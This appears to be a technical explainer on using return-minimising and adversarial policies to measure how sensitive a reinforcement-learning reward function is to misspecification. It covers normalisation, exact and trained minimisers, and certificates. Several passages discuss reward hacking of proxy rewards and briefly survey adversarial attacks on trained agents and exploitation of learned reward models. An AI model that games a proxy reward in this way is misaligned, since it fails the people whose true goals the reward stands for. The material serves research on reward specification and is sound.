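# Using return-minimising and adversarial policies to test how sensitive a reward function is to its specification

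## What a return-minimising policy is and what the test asks

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, to collect as much total reward as possible. The reward is a number given for each step the agent takes, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. People usually want to find the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, but the behaviour that earns the least is equally well defined, and a computer can find it in the same way. Knowing the worst possible score helps a tester judge how serious a shortfall is. A score 40 points below the best possible is close to the best if the worst is 4,000 points below it, but close to the worst if the worst is only 41 points below. A tester who knows both the best and worst scores can ask how far a mistake in the reward function would lower the agent's score, as a fraction of the range between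 them.

### Policies, returns and occupancy

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring how far apart two reward functions are, writes it as a tuple (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

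*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream and has to work out what she likes. In an MDP of this example, the state could be Alice's health, the action could be the dinner the assistant serves, and the reward could be how well off she is that evening. One policy would then be to serve vegetables when her health is poor and ice cream otherwise.

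Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead enters the sum multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.95 a reward two weeks of dinners away counts about half. The return of a policy is the total it earns on average over all the ways events might unfold:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Marklund and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step instead, which needs no discount rate. "Return" covers both versions here.

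There is a second way to write the same quantity, and most of the theory rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ), which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses, makes the shares add up to one. The return is Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ), where R(s, a) is the reward averaged over the possible next states. Suppose a dinner of vegetables is worth 1 to Alice and ice cream 3, whatever her health, and the assistant spends 70% of discounted time on vegetables. The weighted reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and at γ = 0.95 the return is 32.

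So the return is linear in the occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a finite MDP, the occupancy measures that policies can reach form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners all come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on such a solid reaches its highest and lowest values at corners. The worst policy is therefore the same kind of object as the best one, and no harder to define.

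### The minimising policy

A minimising policy under R is one with the lowest achievable return. Flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every return, which gives the one line that the whole method depends on:

J₋R(π) = −J_R(π) for every π, so argmin J_R = argmax J₋R

The minimising policy for R is the optimal policy for −R, so any algorithm that finds optimal policies can also find minimising ones. Skalse and colleagues find theirs by running an ordinary planning algorithm on the negated reward.

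A return-minimising policy is different from an incompetent one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as a rare task where a person can write the reward down exactly: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for everything else. A player who moves at random will sometimes draw. The minimising player gets itself checkmated as reliably as its opponent's play allows, and under discounting it also prefers to lose soon. Losing on purpose can take as much foresight as winning, so an untrained agent does not achieve the lowest possible return.

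### What the test measures

Outside games like chess, the reward function an agent is given is usually a proxy for the true reward, which states what people want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists hand-crafted objectives and models fitted to noisy human feedback as two common origins of proxies. Karwowski and colleagues compare proxies to exam scores, which track knowledge reasonably well until students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health. An assistant that infers that she enjoys them will serve her more vegetables, when she would have been better off with a healthier ice cream.

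Four quantities turn this into a measurement. All of them use the true reward, over a stated class of policies.

- The return range is max J − min J.
- The normalised return of a policy is (J(π) − min J) / (max J − min J). It is 1 for the optimal policy and 0 for the minimising one.
- Optimal-policy regret is the true return lost by following the proxy's optimal policy in place of the true one, divided by the return range.
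- Worst-case regret is stricter. It is the largest true loss, again divided by the range, from moving between any two policies when the proxy does not rank the new one lower.

Specification sensitivity is how much normalised true return an agent loses when the reward function has an error of a given size and kind. The test measures how far optimising a reward with that error takes the agent from the best achievable outcome, and how close it comes to the worst.

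The numerical gap between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies, as Skalse and colleagues explain in a footnote. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant makes the gap enormous but doesn't change how it ranks policies. For a tiny positive ε, εR and −εR are nearly identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Reversing the sign is the worst possible error, since the optimal policy for −R is the minimising policy for R and has a regret of exactly 1. The same objection applies to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting*, which defines reward hacking as the proxy greatly overestimating the true reward at some state-action pair. An overestimate does no harm at a state that no good proxy policy visits. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, is also harmless because it leaves the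 ranking of policies unchanged, even when the addition is large at a single step.

Sensitivity also tends to come in jumps. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, lets users edit the reward for falling into a pit on a small grid. Below a pit reward of 7.774, the optimal policy avoids the pits, so the error does not affect how well an ideal optimiser performs. Above that value, the optimal policy heads straight for the nearest pit. The jump occurs because one corner of the polytope stays optimal over a range of rewards, until the reward changes enough that another corner becomes better.

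One estimate of how often a random error matters comes from Karwowski and colleagues, who blended true rewards with unrelated ones in gridworlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments, and optimised the blends with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. This figure leaves out proxies that lead steadily to a mediocre policy without an earlier peak, and randomly drawn rewards may not resemble the mistakes people make, so it is a rough guide at best.

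### Four things called adversarial

The literature uses "adversarial" for at least four set-ups, which differ in what the adversary controls. Only some of them provide much information about a reward function.

The minimising policy controls the agent's own actions. The range between its return and the maximum return shows how much the agent can lose in this environment under this reward. If the range is close to zero, all policies are about equally good and no error in the proxy can do much damage. A wide range doesn't show that any likely error would lead to the lowest return.

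An adversary can instead control the reward function. In one version, it picks the true reward from a set of candidates after the policy is fixed, and training looks for a policy that performs well whichever reward it picks. Karwowski and colleagues derive such a method for the case where the true reward is uncertain. In the other version, the adversary picks the error in the proxy, and an optimiser then maximises the corrupted proxy. This is the most direct test of specification sensitivity, but the result depends heavily on the set of rewards the adversary may choose from. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives an example in which a single policy is the best defence against each of several sets of rewards taken separately, but is not robust against all the sets combined.

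Much of the security literature uses "adversarial policy" in a different sense, to mean an attacker that lowers the return of a victim whose policy is already trained. *CIVA* (2026) describes one such attacker, called PA-AD, which adds a small, bounded disturbance to the victim's observations at each step and receives the negative of the victim's reward. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker is another agent in an environment it shares with the victim. A successful attack of either kind shows that the victim's policy is brittle, but the reward function could still be perfect, since it is used here only to measure performance.

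If an attack only disturbs a victim's observations, the victim's return can't fall below the minimum over all policies, because the victim is still following some policy in the original MDP. This bound no longer applies if another agent interferes with the environment, because that changes the transition function.

Finally, an adversary can be a policy trained to exploit a learned reward model by finding outputs that score high on the model but are actually bad. Ordinary training finds some of these outputs by accident. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows how optimisation amplifies the spurious part. In its two-point example, training on human feedback lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. A policy trained to exploit the reward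 model finds bad outputs faster. Each one proves a specific fault in the model, provided somebody can judge the output without relying on the model. Finding none is weak evidence that the reward model is sound, since the search may have been poor.

### The procedure

1. Fix the environment, the discount rate and the class of policies.
2. Find the highest and the lowest return in that class under the true reward.
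3. Normalise, so that every later result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Compare specifications: find the optimal policy for each candidate proxy and score it under the true reward.
5. Search for the error, of a stated size and kind, that costs the most.
6. Check by training an agent on the proxy and scoring what it learns.

The discount rate γ can affect which policies minimise return without affecting which policies maximise it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example of a reward function whose optimal policies are the same at every discount rate, but whose negation has optimal policies that change with the rate. Those are the original function's return-minimising policies, so a tester who varied γ and checked only the best policy would miss the change in the worst one.

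A harder problem is that the procedure scores everything against a true reward, which nobody has outside toy problems. The tester can instead treat the best available reward function as the truth and introduce an error its writers might plausibly have made, such as rewarding a means as though it were an end. Or the tester can list several candidate reward functions and score the optimal policy for each under all the others. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the second idea in a method that looks for two policies, each optimal under its own reward function but poor under the other's, and asks a person to choose between them. Either way, the result depends on the candidates, and the test does not cover errors that nobody thought of.

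Training comes last because a bad result may come from the reward or from the optimiser. Skalse and colleagues object to judging a reward by training alone, partly for this reason and partly because of the resources it takes. In the pit example, a pit reward of 5 was below the threshold at which entering the pit becomes optimal, but the trained agent entered it because training had not got far enough to find the better route. The tool's developers at first mistook this for reward hacking. With a reward of 20, the agent entered the pit in all ten runs, and doing so was optimal under the misspecified reward. Computing the optimal policy before training shows whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault.

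Training can also depart from the computed optimum in the proxy's favour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy step by step towards better-rewarded outputs. Under the true reward, the policy can settle on a mediocre output and take arbitrarily long to leave it. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output no credit reaches the best output sooner. Conversely, a proxy that gives middling credit to a bad output can stall training without any reward hacking. The calculated regret assumes perfect optimisation, so real agents may do better or worse than it suggests.

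The most likely user of this test is an engineer who has a reward function and is about to start an expensive training run. Someone comparing reward-learning algorithms might also use it, as might an outside reviewer who has been told that a reward is safe to optimise. If a plausible error brings the normalised return close to 0, the sensible choices are to repair the part of the reward that the search identified, to ask people more questions about that part, or to stop optimising early, for which Karwowski and colleagues offer a method. If no plausible error lowers the return by more than a few hundredths of its range, a crude proxy is probably good enough in that environment. Each environment needs its own test, because the transition function affects the shape of the polytope and therefore how large an error can be before it matters.

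## How to construct the minimising policy

A tester can calculate the lowest possible return exactly if the environment is small enough for a computer to list every state. In a larger environment, the tester has to train an agent to minimise the return, which gives only an estimate.

A tiny environment can explain most of the methods. An agent receives a reward of +1 at every step and has two actions. Staying leads to another identical step, while exiting ends the episode after that step's reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and exiting immediately gives a return of 1.

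### Exact methods

Value iteration finds V(s), the return from state s onwards. It starts with a guess for every state. It then replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state, assuming the agent takes the best action. To find the lowest return, assume the worst action instead:

V(s) ← min over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

In the example, the guess starts at 0. Staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and exiting is worth 1, so the new guess is 1. On the next pass, staying is worth 1.9 and exiting is still worth 1, so the guess stays at 1, which is correct. With max in place of min, the guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10.

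*Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, proves that the min version of the update has the same guarantees as the usual one. In a finite discounted problem, exactly one V is left unchanged by the update, and it gives the lowest return from every state. Any policy that always picks a minimising action under that V is a minimising policy. The proof swaps "greater than" and "less than" throughout, which turns a theorem about the best policy into one about the worst. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and changing its actions, also finds an exact minimising policy in finitely many rounds. Minimisation is a standard use of these methods, and the book's first example of it is finding the cheapest route through a network.

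The other exact method is a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are the occupancy shares d(s, a):

minimise Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) τ(s′ | s, a) for every s′, and d ≥ 0

The constraint requires the time an agent spends in a state to equal the time contributed by starting there plus the time contributed by arriving there from any state, including the same one. Dividing the minimum by (1 − γ) gives the lowest return. Dividing d(s, a) by the sum of d over all actions in s gives the probability of taking action a in state s. If that sum is zero, the policy never visits s, and any action can be assigned there.

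In the example, let x be the share of discounted time that the agent spends on staying. The constraint fixes the share for exiting at 0.1 − 0.1x, and the return is 1 + 9x. Since x ranges from 0 to 1, the polytope of reachable occupancy measures is a line segment. Its endpoints are exiting at once (x = 0), with a return of 1, and staying for ever (x = 1), with a return of 10.

Policy iteration is usually faster than solving the linear programme. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* as the most efficient exact method in practice. The linear programme is more useful when the tester wants to restrict the class of policies, because many restrictions can be added as constraints.

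### Certifying a floor

A program that reports a lowest return might have a bug, or might have stopped too early. A certificate is a set of numbers that lets somebody else confirm the result without trusting the program. For a floor under the return, the certificate is any V that satisfies

V(s) ≤ min over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ] for every state s

Every such V is at or below the lowest achievable return from every state. If T is the min update, the condition is V ≤ TV. Raising a guess never lowers its update, so applying T to both sides gives TV ≤ T²V, then T²V ≤ T³V, and so on. The sequence V, TV, T²V, … therefore never decreases, and it converges to the true minimum, so V can't be above that minimum. Checking the condition takes one pass over the states and actions, however long it took to compute V.

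In the example, the value after exiting is 0. A floor of 0 for the starting state passes because both actions give 1. A floor of 1 also passes, but any higher floor, such as 1.5, fails because exiting gives only 1.

The smallest reward on any single step, divided by (1 − γ), is always a valid floor and needs no planning, though it may be far too low to be useful. (In an environment that can end, the 0 that the agent earns after the end counts as a reward.) If V breaks the inequality by at most δ, subtracting δ / (1 − γ) from every value makes it valid. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the floor by 1. A tester who solves the linear programme gets a certificate with almost no extra work, because most solvers return the dual variables along with the answer, and these are the highest V that satisfies the inequality.

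Reversing the inequality and using max gives a certified ceiling in the same way. The true return range is then at most the certified ceiling minus the certified floor, and at least the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies found. If these two bounds are close, the tester knows the range well enough.

If value iteration starts from a valid lower bound, every later estimate should also be a valid lower bound, but Chatterjee and colleagues found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic usually breaks the inequality by a tiny amount. They suggest rounding every operation in the safe direction, or updating only part of the way at each pass so that the values keep a small margin. They then check the final values with exact fractions. They built this into Storm, a program for analysing MDPs, and the checks exposed bugs in their own code.

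The other problem appears without discounting. A state that gives no reward and leads only back to itself has a return of 0, but the condition there becomes V ≤ 0 + V, which is true for any floor, however high. With γ = 0.9 it becomes V ≤ 0.9V, which rules out any floor above 0. Chatterjee and colleagues have a similar problem with undiscounted costs that accumulate until the agent reaches a target. They count the cost as infinite if the agent never reaches it, and an infinite floor can then pass at a state whose real cost is finite. Their certificates therefore include a second number for each state, used to show that no policy is certain to reach the target from any state with an infinite floor.

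### Training on the negated reward

Most environments that people care about have too many states for these methods. The usual substitute is to flip the sign of every reward and train an agent as normal.

The trained policy's true return can't be below the minimum and is usually above it, so it gives an upper estimate of the minimum. If the true minimum is −100 and the trained policy only reaches −60, the range of returns looks 40 points narrower than it is, and any loss expressed as a fraction of that range looks larger.

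Finding a terrible outcome can also be harder than avoiding it. Suppose one unlikely sequence of actions lowers the return by 1,000 points. An agent trained on R can do well without discovering that sequence, but an agent trained on −R has to find it. If it doesn't, the tester will report a minimum return that is 1,000 points too high, and the training curve will look normal.

Training settings that work well for R may work poorly for −R, partly because the sign of the rewards can affect how much an agent explores. This happens in value-based methods, which estimate the return that follows each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The estimates typically start near zero, so if all the rewards are negative, untried actions look better than they are and the agent tries them. If all the rewards are positive, untried actions look worse than they are, and the agent keeps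 repeating actions it has already tried. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to lowering the starting estimates by b / (1 − γ), or 100b when γ = 0.99. In a maze that gave a reward of +1 only at the far corner, subtracting a constant from the rewards made the agent learn much faster and outperform a method that gives agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

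Negating the reward changes how much the agent explores. If R runs from 0 to 1, −R runs from −1 to 0, and the minimiser will probably explore more than the maximiser did. If R consists of penalties, the minimiser will explore less and may settle for the first moderately bad behaviour it finds.

Some training code clips every reward to a range such as −1 to 1 to keep learning stable, which makes a penalty of 100 count the same as a penalty of 1. This may do little harm to an agent trained on R, since it tries to avoid both. But an agent trained on −R will prefer two penalties of 1 to one penalty of 100, so it will miss the worst policy even if its training goes perfectly.

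### Adding a constant to the reward

If the agent's actions don't affect when an episode ends, the tester can address the exploration problem by adding a constant to −R so that it covers the same range as R. For example, if R runs from 0 to 1, the tester would train on 1 − R. When every episode lasts the same number of steps, or none ever ends, the constant changes every policy's return by the same amount. When the agent's actions affect the episode's length, the constant can change some policies' returns more than others, and so change which policy is best.

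In the earlier example of the agent that collects +1 per step, subtracting 2 from every reward makes each reward −1. Staying for ever then has a return of −10 and exiting at once has a return of −1, so the best policy becomes the worst and vice versa. This happens because the constant applies once per step and the two policies take different numbers of steps. After discounting, staying amounts to ten steps and loses 20 points, while exiting takes one step and loses 2.

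Adding a constant to the reward can ruin a minimising run. An agent trained on −R, which pays −1 per step, would learn to exit at once, which is the minimising policy under R. If the tester adds 2 to make the training rewards positive, the agent earns +1 per step and learns to stay for ever, which is the best policy under R. The tester would then record 10 as the lowest return, find that the highest is also 10, and wrongly conclude that no mistake in the reward could matter in this environment.

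The tester can leave the constant out, or keep applying it after the agent exits. Subtracting 2 on every step, including every step after the exit, lowers both returns by 20, to −10 for staying and −19 for exiting, so staying is still better, as it was originally.

Adding a constant to the reward can change what an agent learns, even when episodes have a fixed length. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated computer network over episodes of 100 steps. One reward function gave +1 for each step on which no machine was compromised and 0 otherwise. They made a second version by subtracting 1 from each reward (giving 0 and −1), which does not change how policies rank. They trained 25 agents on each version in a network of ten machines, using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. In one setting, where the defender moved before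 the attacker and had only two kinds of action, 10 agents reached the optimum under the original reward and 20 under the shifted one. In the three other settings for which they counted optimal runs, all 25 agents reached it under both rewards.

When Bates and colleagues tried a wider set of constants, they at first saw large effects on performance, which they traced to the PPO code. PPO trains a policy and an estimate of future reward together, and the code put a single limit on the size of both updates. Shifting the reward caused large errors in the estimate, and correcting them used up the limit, so the policy could change only a little. Most of the differences disappeared with separate limits, separate networks and some retuning, and the team concluded that the sign of the reward is not the main factor in how well agents perform.

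Their explanation doesn't seem to account for the jump from 10 to 20, since they measured more strain on the shared limit with the shifted reward than with the original. Sun and colleagues would predict a jump in this direction, but their theory covers value-based methods, and PPO isn't one. Either way, negating a reward changes the scale and sign of everything the algorithm has to estimate, so it is worth tuning the minimiser separately and giving it at least as much computing time as the maximiser.

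### Checking a trained minimiser

Since no policy can earn less than the true minimum, a tester can try many bad policies and keep the lowest return. Some of these policies should come from repeated training with different random seeds. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents on the original +1 reward in a 50-machine version of the network, with the same simple actions and the defender again moving first. Only 2 of them reached the optimum. A tester who ran five seeds instead of 25 would have missed the optimum about two times in three.

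More seeds won't help if the algorithm fails in the same way every time, so some runs should use a different kind of algorithm. Value-based and policy-gradient methods explore differently, which makes them less likely to both miss the same disastrous outcome.

The tester can check the trained minimiser against two kinds of policy with very little work. The first is an agent that acts at random. If it gets a lower return than the minimiser, training has failed. The second is a few simple policies that a person writes to be as harmful as possible. For the assistant that chooses Alice's dinners, one script could serve ice cream whenever her health is poor and vegetables whenever it is good. If a script like this gets a lower return than the trained agent, the tester should use the script's return as the estimate and find out what the training missed. Starting a new training run from the script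 is often a good way to lower the estimate further.

The lowest of many noisy average returns tends to be an underestimate, because choosing the lowest favours policies that had unlucky episodes as well as those that behave badly. Running the chosen policy again on fresh episodes removes this bias. If the exact methods can solve a small version of the environment, it is also worth running the whole training procedure there first to see how close it gets to the known minimum.

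### Choosing the class of policies

The lowest return depends on which policies are included, so the tester needs to specify them. Including all policies shows how badly things could go in the environment. If training will keep the agent close to an existing reference policy, as training on human feedback often does for language models, policies far from the reference are irrelevant. If something else already prevents certain behaviour, such as a speed limiter on a vehicle, the tester may want to include only policies that respect that limit.

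The highest and lowest returns used for normalising have to come from the same class of policies. Suppose the safe policies for a delivery robot earn between 40 and 50, while the worst policy of all drives into a crowd and earns −1,000. A robot that earns 40 is the worst that the safety rules allow, so its normalised return within the safe class is 0. If the tester takes the highest return from the safe policies but the lowest from all policies, the same robot scores 1,040 / 1,050, or 0.99. Taking the lowest return from the safe policies and the highest from all policies is just as misleading. If an unsafe policy could earn 90 by speeding, the best safe robot would score only 0.2.

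A limit on average cost, or on how often the agent does something, adds one linear constraint to the linear programme. Suppose the agent in the first example may spend at most half of its discounted time staying. Its return is still 1 + 9x, but x can now be at most 0.5, so the return ranges from 1 to 5.5. To reach 5.5, the agent has to stay with probability 10/11 at each step and exit otherwise. Ordinary value iteration wouldn't find this policy, because it chooses one action per state and the limit applies to the policy as a whole.

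The tester needs to search separately for the worst policy near a reference policy, which may not be the one that moves furthest towards the worst policy overall. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper on attacking trained agents, proves this with a single choice among three actions. Suppose the actions give rewards of 10, 2 and 0, and the reference policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a return of 5.6. The worst policy overall always takes the third action. If the tester may move only 0.1 of probability to the third action, taking it from the second lowers the return to 5.4, but taking it from the first lowers it to 4.6. Both changes move the policy equally far towards the worst policy overall, but the return falls five times as much when the probability comes from the first action.

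A lower bound on return that has been certified for all policies also holds for any smaller class, since removing policies can't lower the minimum. But it may be far below the smaller class's actual minimum, as in the robot example.

### Why behaviour alone does not identify a minimiser

Somebody who sees only what an agent does can't tell whether it is maximising one reward function or minimising the opposite one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise by separating an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. For every planner p they define a negative planner, −p, which does with R what p would do with −R:

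−p(R) = p(−R)

If p is a perfect maximiser, then −p is a perfect minimiser. Because −p(−R) = p(R), a maximiser given R behaves exactly like a minimiser given −R. Watching the agent in more environments can't distinguish the two, because they behave identically in all of them. An assistant that always serves Alice vegetables might be maximising a reward for her health or, with equal skill, minimising a reward for her illness.

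Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explaining behaviour with a planner and reward (p, R) is not much simpler than explaining it with (−p, −R), if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning one pair into the other takes two minus signs, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make either description arbitrarily short, and they call their version of the claim semi-formal for that reason. They conclude that inferring a reward from behaviour requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that no amount of observation can supply.

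An outside reviewer who has only recordings of an agent behaving badly can't tell whether it minimised the true reward on purpose or maximised a faulty proxy. To find out, the reviewer needs the reward function the agent trained on, including its sign and any added constant. The tester who trained a minimiser already knows the planner and the reward, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the calculation of the floor.

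## How the best and worst returns bound and scale performance

Once a tester has the lowest and highest returns, every other policy in the class falls somewhere between them. Suppose the worst policy in an environment earns −100, the best earns 12, and the policy under test earns 11. To turn that 11 into a score, the tester can send the worst return to 0 and the best to 1, and keep equal differences in return equal. Only the formula for normalised return does this:

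N(π) = (J(π) − min J) / (max J − min J)

The policy under test has a normalised return N(π) of 111/112, or about 0.99. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, instead uses 1 − N(π), which it calls proportional regret. Here it is 1/112, meaning that the policy falls short of the best return by 1/112 of the range between the worst and best returns. Optimal-policy regret is the proportional regret of the proxy's optimal policy.

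Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, a policy that scores 0.7, for example, earns the same average return as an agent that follows the optimal policy in 70% of episodes and the return-minimising policy in the other 30%.

The tester may know the lowest and highest possible returns, the floor and ceiling, only approximately. Raising either one lowers a policy's score, so the lowest possible score comes from the worst return found and the certified ceiling, and the highest comes from the certified floor and the best return found. Suppose the worst and best policies found earn −100 and 12, and the certified floor and ceiling are −120 and 13. The policy that earns 11 then scores between 111/113 (0.982) and 131/132 (0.992). Most of that gap comes from the 1-point uncertainty in the ceiling, and very little from the 20-point uncertainty in the floor. For a policy near the top of the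 range, it is therefore more useful to reduce the uncertainty in the ceiling first.

### Changes to the reward that leave the score alone

Two people can write the same preferences as different reward functions, and a useful score should be the same for both functions. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, which cancels from the numerator and denominator of the score.

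Over a whole run, potential shaping nearly cancels out, because the γΦ(s′) from one step meets the −Φ(s) from the next:

Σₜ γ^t [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Subtracting min J removes this shift. If an episode ends after T steps, a term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, so the designer has to set Φ to 0 in every final state.

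A constant added to every reward drops out in the same way, unless the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

Skalse and colleagues include one more harmless change, which redistributes reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. They cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and this redistribution turns one into the other. None of these three changes affects the normalised return, so two reward functions that rank all policies the same way also give each policy the same normalised return.

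### When the range is zero

The formula divides by the return range, so it is undefined when the range is zero. In Proposition 4, Skalse and colleagues identify the reward functions for which this happens.

Since many reward functions produce the same ranking, the paper first picks one representative from each family whose members differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, calculate V(s), the return from each state onwards under π, and replace the reward with

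E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. Proposition 4 says that, on these standardised rewards, max J − min J is a norm, which is the mathematical term for a measure of size. A norm has to satisfy four conditions:

- It is never negative. The highest return can't be below the lowest.
- Multiplying the reward by c multiplies the norm by |c|. A negative c swaps the best and worst policies, but the distance between them still scales by |c|.
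- The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Under R₁ + R₂, no policy can beat the best return under R₁ plus the best under R₂, or fall below the two worst returns added together.
- Only the reward that is 0 everywhere has a norm of 0. If the range is zero, all policies tie, just as they do when every reward is 0. By the theorem about rankings, the two reward functions differ only by shaping and redistribution, and standardising removes both.

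If the best and worst returns are equal, the reward function ranks no policy above another, even if individual rewards are large. For example, a reward function made only of shaping terms might give thousands of points on some steps and still leave every policy with the same return.

The discount rate can also produce a zero range. In Turner's set-up the reward depends only on the current state, so at γ = 0 only the starting state counts and every policy earns the same return. He sets proportional regret to 0 in such cases, because no policy falls short of the best. A tester should report the zero range too, since a regret of 0 could otherwise be mistaken for good performance. If the range is above zero but smaller than the run-to-run variation in measured returns, the score is mostly noise.

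### Other ways to score the same policy

Suppose an agent that acts at random earns 10 in the first example. The policy that earns 11 then looks very different under each of four common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute regret | 12 − 11 | 1 | Changes with the scale of the reward |
| Ratio regret | (12 − 11) / 12 | 0.08 | Changes with added constants, and fails when the best return is zero or negative |
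| Score against random | (11 − 10) / (12 − 10) | 0.5 | Hides the floor |
| Normalised return | (11 + 100) / (12 + 100) | 0.99 | One disastrous policy can stretch the range |

Absolute regret is useful for decisions about costs, provided the reward has a real unit. If a point is worth £1, the tester can compare a loss of £1 per episode with the price of writing a better reward function. Absolute regret also works for comparing methods in one environment under one true reward, which is how *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* mostly uses it. It is misleading for comparisons across environments, because multiplying the rewards by 10 turns a regret of 1 into 10.

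Ratio regret suits quantities with a natural zero, such as parcels delivered. If episodes have a fixed length, adding a constant to the reward can raise every return by 1,000. The ratio then falls from 8% to 0.1%, although the policies are unchanged. If the constant instead lowers every return by 20, the best policy earns −8, the tested one earns −9, and the ratio is −12.5%, so a policy that is worse than the best appears to have negative regret.

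A tester might also divide the loss by the size of the rewards, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. Skalse and colleagues object that this number can be enormous even when the range of possible returns is tiny. A policy could then lose nearly that whole range, and the divided loss would still be close to zero.

The score against random is useful for measuring how well a learning algorithm has done. For eight simulated robot tasks, *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* gives 0 to a random policy and 100 to one trained on the true reward, then averages the results. In the example, the policy has made half of the improvement available over acting at random. But the random agent itself has a normalised return of 0.98, because almost the whole range of returns lies below it. A tester needs to know how far returns can fall below random to judge how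 much harm a reward error could do.

The score against random also has no fixed minimum. A policy that earned −100 would score −55, or −5,500 on the scale out of 100, and one such result could dominate the average over all eight tasks.

The random policy also depends on how the environment lists its actions. Suppose one button earns 0, another earns 1, and the tested policy earns 0.8. Pressing a button at random earns 0.5 on average, so the policy scores 0.6 against random. If the designer adds a second button that earns 0, random pressing earns 1/3 and the same policy scores 0.7. Its normalised return is 0.8 in both cases.

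In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining conflicting moral theories, Armstrong, who co-wrote the argument about negative planners, compares five scales. He finds that only the one running from worst to best passes three tests: it treats a utility function and its negation alike, ignores duplicate policies, and isn't affected by irrelevant details such as the colour of ink in a proposal. He still finds the scale from random to best more appealing, because an agent's job is to improve on random behaviour and it is not obvious why the worst case should matter. In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he concedes that "random policy" is not well defined. The worst case does matter when testing a reward function, because a wrong reward can push an agent towards it.

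### Why no fixed policy can guarantee more than half

Multiplying the reward by a negative number changes the score in a simple way. Under −R, the best return is −min J and the worst is −max J, so

N₋R(π) = (−J(π) + max J) / (−min J + max J) = 1 − N_R(π)

A policy's normalised returns under R and −R add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less. If either reward might be the true one, no fixed policy can guarantee a normalised return above 0.5. Turner proves this for any set of candidate rewards that contains R and −mR + b, where m is positive and b is any constant, as long as the best and worst returns differ.

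When the candidate reward functions are a single pair of opposites, the agent can achieve exactly half by tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policy and the worst. With more candidates, the guarantee can be lower. If only one of three rooms gives reward and the agent doesn't know which, the most it can guarantee is a third, by spending equal time in each.

The conditions are fairly easy to meet. Suppose a designer knows only that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If R fits this description, so does 1 − R, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Limits on the size of the rewards therefore provide no information about which behaviour people want. Narrowing them to 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't help, because 1 − R still lies between them.

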